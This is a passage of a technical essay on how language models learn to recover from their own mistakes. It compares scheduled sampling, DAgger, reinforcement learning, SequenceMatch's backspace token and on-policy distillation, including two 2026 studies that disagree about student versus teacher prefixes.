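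In the earlier example of two-word answers, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and "please" follows "yes" and "thanks" follows "no" 99% of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a model that matches the data exactly has a loss of 0.81 nats. The lowest possible loss is 0.19 nats, reached by a model that writes "please" after "yes" only 74.5% of the time. At $\varepsilon=0$, the best model writes "please" half the time, whatever the first word was. More data would only make training more certain to produce these models.

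Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorizing which tokens are common at each position. Such a model recovers from mistakes only because its predictions don't depend on them. He suspected that the good caption scores came from stopping training before it converged.

The flaw matters less when the input determines the output. If a sentence has only one correct parse, the right token at position two doesn't depend on the model's token at position one, so $p_2$ is the correct target. Bengio and colleagues also tested parsing, where perplexity was 1.1, compared with 7 for captions. Their method raised the F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1. The speech models of Della Libera and colleagues gained a lot from late training on their own tokens, and in that task the recording, though noisy, determined most of the words.

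*Professor Forcing* (2016) repeated Huszár's objection and added that the original target becomes more doubtful when the model writes several tokens in a row. It still took the gains in robustness as a sign that something about teacher forcing needed fixing.

### Asking an expert

Suppose the training text is "yes please" and the model writes "no" instead of "yes". Scheduled sampling may still train it to write "please" next. In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, an expert instead chooses what should follow "no".

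In each round of training, a mixture of the expert and the current model chooses the actions, with the expert's share written as $\beta$ in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018). The expert then gives the right action for every state the mixture reached. The program trains a new model on these examples and those from all earlier rounds, so the new model has to do well on every path seen so far, not just the latest ones.

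In the G/B example, a thousand rollouts contain about 8,260 steps after a B, whereas a thousand data sequences contain about 110. The expert answers G at 90% of the rollout steps after a B, so training on them soon gives the model plenty of examples of how to leave a run of B's.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert. Either expert could choose an action in an unusual position. For text, a person would have to choose the next word after thousands of odd, half-finished passages, which is slow and expensive. The method became practical for language models once a stronger model could serve as the expert.

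### Scoring whole rollouts

Sequence-level reinforcement learning doesn't need a right next token, only a score $R(x)$ for each complete response that the model writes. The gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[R(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Every token gets credit or blame for the score of the whole text, including the part that comes after it. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Over many rollouts, training favors the tokens that usually lead to a good score.

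A single score provides very little information about a thousand-token response. GRPO, for example, compares several responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and the identical scores provide no information about which tokens to change.

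The objective is also different. Teacher forcing trains a model to reproduce the data, while a model that maximizes expected score may give the same successful answer every time. That is fine for arithmetic but less suitable for writing stories.

### Letting the model delete a token

All of these methods leave a bad token in the text. Cundy and Ermon argue that some tokens have no natural continuation, so learning to continue from them won't help. Their method, SequenceMatch, adds a backspace action that deletes the previous token.

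Deleting tokens gets around the earlier result that recovery can't reduce the divergence between prefix distributions. Suppose a model writes B as its first token with probability 0.01, compared with 0.001 in the data. If it deletes 90% of those B's and draws again, the finished texts begin with B with probability 0.00101, and the reverse KL from that token falls from 0.014 nats to almost zero.

Cundy and Ermon also replace the forward KL. They use a $\chi^2$ divergence between the data and an equal mixture of data and model, which for two distributions over texts works out as

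$$\frac12\sum_x\frac{\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A text $x$ that never occurs in the data adds $q(x)/2$ to the loss, where $q(x)$ is the model's probability of generating it. The loss therefore penalizes nonsense directly, but its total never exceeds 1. In practice, the loss compares how often each prefix occurs together with each next action, because a model that can delete tokens may reach the same prefix twice while generating one text. Training uses data sequences and stored rollouts from slightly older versions of the model, which avoids generating new rollouts at every step.

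Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so the researchers inserted random tokens, each followed by a backspace, into some training sequences to show the model what the action is for.

The SequenceMatch paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. SequenceMatch was more accurate than ordinary training, but only slightly so without the inserted mistakes. The paper also tested four partly written answers with wrong digits added. The model deleted the wrong digits each time but didn't always reach the right answer afterwards.

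On web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.84 for ordinary training with a backspace. The error margins were 0.02 to 0.03, so the gain is real but modest. The backspace alone had no measurable effect, and the new loss seems to matter more. Perplexity got slightly worse, from 6.99 to 7.13, as expected when training no longer minimizes the forward KL.

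### On-policy distillation

Huszár's own preference was the reverse KL, on the grounds that people judge a generator by whether its samples look natural. In the language of reinforcement learning, this means using the score

$$R(x)=\log p(x)-\log q(x),$$

whose average over rollouts is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The $\log q(x)$ matters. With $\log p(x)$ alone, the best model would always write the single most probable text. Huszár considered the objective impractical, because a corpus is only a sample from $p$ and gives no probability for a new text.

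A teacher model can supply that probability, so on-policy distillation uses one as $p$. The student, $q$, generates a response to a prompt. The teacher processes the finished response in a single pass and returns its next-token distribution at every position. The program computes the KL between teacher and student at each prefix and updates the student to reduce it. It then discards the response, and the updated student generates new ones.

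A 1,000-token response gives the model 1,000 distributions to learn from, while an outcome score gives it one number. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families trained partly with this method.

When the per-step KLs are reverse KLs, their sum over student prefixes equals the reverse sequence-level KL, but the usual update follows only part of that KL's gradient.

### The missing part of the gradient

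Write $D_t$ for the reverse per-step KL at the prefix $x_{<t}$, as before. The sequence-level KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_{<t}}q(x_{<t})\,D_t.$$

The student's parameters affect both factors. They change the predictions after a prefix, and they change how often the prefix occurs. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_{<t}}q(x_{<t})\,\nabla D_t+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x_{<t}}D_t\,\nabla q(x_{<t}).$$

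The usual update treats the sampled text as fixed, so it includes only the first sum. To see what the second one does, note that $q(x_{<t})$ is a product of next-token probabilities, so its gradient is $q(x_{<t})$ times the sum of the gradients of their logarithms. Collecting the terms that belong to each token turns the second sum into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_{s>t}D_s\Big].$$

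The divergence at each step is attributed to every earlier token. Tang and Munos derive the same split using sampled log-ratios instead of the exact $D_s$.

Here are both parts for the original G/B model over 100 tokens, as derivatives of the reverse KL with respect to its two probabilities:

| Probability | Usual update | Missing part | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| B after a G | 212 | 1,323 | 1,535 |
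| B after a B | 36 | 118 | 154 |

Lowering the probability of a first B by 0.001 would reduce the total by about 1.5 nats, and the usual update accounts for only 0.2 of that. The part it omits has the same sign here, so the update still moves in the right direction.

The usual update also has the right endpoint if the student can match the teacher everywhere, since every $D_t$ and its gradient are then zero. A small student may not be able to. The full gradient would steer such a student away from prefixes where it matches the teacher poorly, even if the teacher often produces them. The usual update has no term that does this.

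The second part is left out because it is noisy, as it multiplies each token's gradient by a sum over the whole remaining text. Tang and Munos tried estimates of the full gradient while distilling a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. These estimates lowered the sequence-level KL faster than the best token-level loss, and methods for reducing the noise helped further. This is a good argument for using the full gradient when teacher and student are far apart, but the experiment didn't measure whether the student also gives better answers.

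### What each pairing trains

Zhao and colleagues match each of the four pairings of prefix source and KL direction to a familiar kind of training.

Forward KL on teacher prefixes is ordinary supervised training, except that the student learns from the teacher's whole distribution rather than from one sampled token. The prefixes don't depend on the student, so the gradient is complete. Forward KL on student prefixes is DAgger with the teacher as the expert, though strictly only if training keeps the examples from earlier rounds.

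Standard on-policy distillation minimizes reverse KL on prefixes the student generated, with a reward of $\log p-\log q$ for each token. If the teacher generated the prefixes instead, the student gets the same reward, but only at positions the teacher reached. This resembles offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recordings.

The G/B example shows where each pairing produces the largest gradients. The table gives the gradient on B's score (its input to the softmax), summed over 100 steps with the prefixes held fixed. A larger number means a stronger push to make B less likely.

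| Prefixes | Per-step KL | Push after a G | Push after a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Student | Forward | 0.83 | 6.61 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Student | Reverse | 2.10 | 3.27 |

Training on the teacher's prefixes almost entirely teaches the student to avoid the first B, while training on the student's own prefixes mostly teaches it to get out of a run of B's.

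The KL direction matters most when the student puts nearly all its probability on one token. For forward KL, the gradient on a token's score is $q-p$, which lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL, it is $q$ times the difference between the token's log-ratio and the per-step KL. If the student repeats a B with probability 0.999, forward KL pushes the score of G up by 0.90 per step, but reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.009 because the student almost never writes the G that it should learn.

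Reverse KL can also produce huge gradients when the student assigns high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher. Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in the prefixes can then change the reverse-KL update by any amount. For forward KL, the change is at most proportional to the total variation distance between the two sources of text, provided that small changes in the network's weights don't change its scores too much. They therefore expected reverse KL to depend far more on the source of the prefixes.

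### Two studies that disagree

Two groups tested all four pairings in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

In May, Zhao and colleagues reported that student prefixes raised average accuracy by 1.80 percentage points for the same number of training steps. The student was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained the student on maths problems, with responses cut off at either 128 or 4,096 tokens, and tested it on four maths benchmarks.

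The gain requires extra computation. The student has to generate new text throughout training, whereas the teacher's texts can be generated once and stored with the probabilities. In one comparison with 128-token responses, training on teacher prefixes reached about 38–40% on MATH500 with much less computation than training on student prefixes needed.

In September, Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent gain from training on the student's own prefixes. They mainly distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best setting with student prefixes averaged 72%, and the best with teacher prefixes averaged 73%. Students trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% across both prefix sources and both learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights), while those trained with reverse KL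 scored between 35% and 72%.

A good part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups summarize their results. Zhao and colleagues average over matched pairs of runs, while Piskorz and colleagues compare the best runs. The accuracies that Piskorz and colleagues report for the medical questions, in percent, show how much this matters:

| Per-step KL | Learning rate | Student prefixes | Teacher prefixes |
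|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.00001 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Forward | 0.00005 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Reverse | 0.00001 | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Reverse | 0.00005 | 59.3 | 46.0 |

Averaged over the four rows, student prefixes are 17 points better. The best entries in the two columns differ by only 1.1 points. Nearly all of the average gain comes from reverse KL on teacher prefixes, a combination that one can simply avoid. (The 5.7% also varied a lot between runs, and rose to 27% when the teacher sampled at a higher temperature.)

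Length probably explains much of the rest. Averaging the scores that Zhao and colleagues publish, over both teachers and all four benchmarks, gives these gains from student prefixes in percentage points:

| Longest training response | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| 4,096 tokens | +4.0 | +3.1 |

With short responses, the two prefix sources perform equally well on average, and student prefixes help only with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues found something close to this with teachers whose answers averaged just 94 to 135 tokens. With long responses, student prefixes help with both forward and reverse KL, as one would expect if teacher and student diverge more as the text gets longer.

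Piskorz and colleagues ran one longer test, on maths problems where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. Reverse KL on student prefixes gave the best result. This is weak evidence, because they ran each setting only once and picked the best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results.

The learning rates differ too. Zhao and colleagues used a single rate of 0.0000005, and Piskorz and colleagues used rates 20 to 100 times as high. Reverse KL was very sensitive to the rate in the tests by Piskorz and colleagues, so its accuracy there reflects the learning rate as much as the objective. Zhao and colleagues found reverse KL better than forward KL by 2.45 points, but this may hold only at low rates. Because they used one low rate and a fixed number of steps, their result may also partly reflect which pairing learns faster rather than which ends up better. No experiment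 has yet varied length, learning rate and model family together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Harder problems and later training

Piskorz and colleagues did find a clear benefit on problems harder than those in training. They trained students on a puzzle that involves making a target number from three given numbers, then tested them with four. Students trained on their own prefixes were 10–15% more accurate, with either KL direction. This may be because students make more mistakes on harder puzzles, and these students had more practice continuing after their own mistakes.

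The advantage didn't reliably persist through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on puzzles with four numbers, the best students were those trained on teacher prefixes, even though they had started near 0%. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed.

Zhao and colleagues saw something similar. During reinforcement learning, one student distilled with reverse KL on its own long responses fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from 40% to 45%. Reverse KL had left very little variety in the first student's answers, and reinforcement learning can't find better answers without variety.

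That student also kept generating text until it reached the length limit. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by starting with short responses and lengthening them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. MATH500 accuracy rose from 47% to 61%, a much larger gain than they got from changing the prefix source.

### When the teacher doesn't know how to continue

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher's prediction is worth copying after any prefix the student writes. Piskorz and colleagues checked how familiar those prefixes were to the teacher. Early in training, the teacher gave the student's tokens an average probability of about 20%, while the student gave them about 80%. The teacher's average on its own text was about 90%.

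In some runs with forward KL on student prefixes, the student's text briefly became almost random, but a researcher watching only the loss would have thought that training was going well. The teacher couldn't predict the next token after these prefixes either, so both distributions were nearly uniform and the KL between them was small.

Somewhat surprisingly, these runs recovered. The teacher's predictions were still useful near the start of each response. As the student improved there, its prefixes stayed coherent for longer, and the teacher's predictions became useful for more of the response. By step 50, the student scored 37% on the science questions and 56% on the medical ones when sampled at a temperature of 0.5. At the training temperature of 1.0, its accuracy on a small sample of science questions was much lower.

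A student may also fail to learn a behavior from the teacher because the student never writes a prefix that elicits it. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with three of the pairings switched to Spanish almost completely. The student trained with reverse KL on its own prefixes mostly stayed in English, probably because the teacher would continue English text in English. Missing a behavior in this way is a problem when the student is meant to learn it, but useful when the behavior is unwanted.

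Even a confident teacher may respond badly to mistakes. Authors remove the false starts from most text before publishing it, so a teacher trained on published text may continue a flawed proof as if nothing were wrong. The stronger model often did this when it took over failed maths solutions. A student that copies this teacher perfectly will do the same, with a reverse KL of zero. If the teacher in the G/B example also repeated a B 90% of the time, distillation would not help the student escape a run of B's.

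Reinforcement learning can reward a recovery that no teacher demonstrates, but only if the model sometimes recovers by chance. The alternative is to write examples of recovery, which need to contain realistic mistakes. In the arithmetic experiment by Cundy and Ermon, inserting plausible wrong digits improved even a model trained with the ordinary loss, while inserting random tokens did not. Plausible wrong steps in a proof are much harder to produce than plausible wrong digits, because they have to resemble the model's own mistakes.
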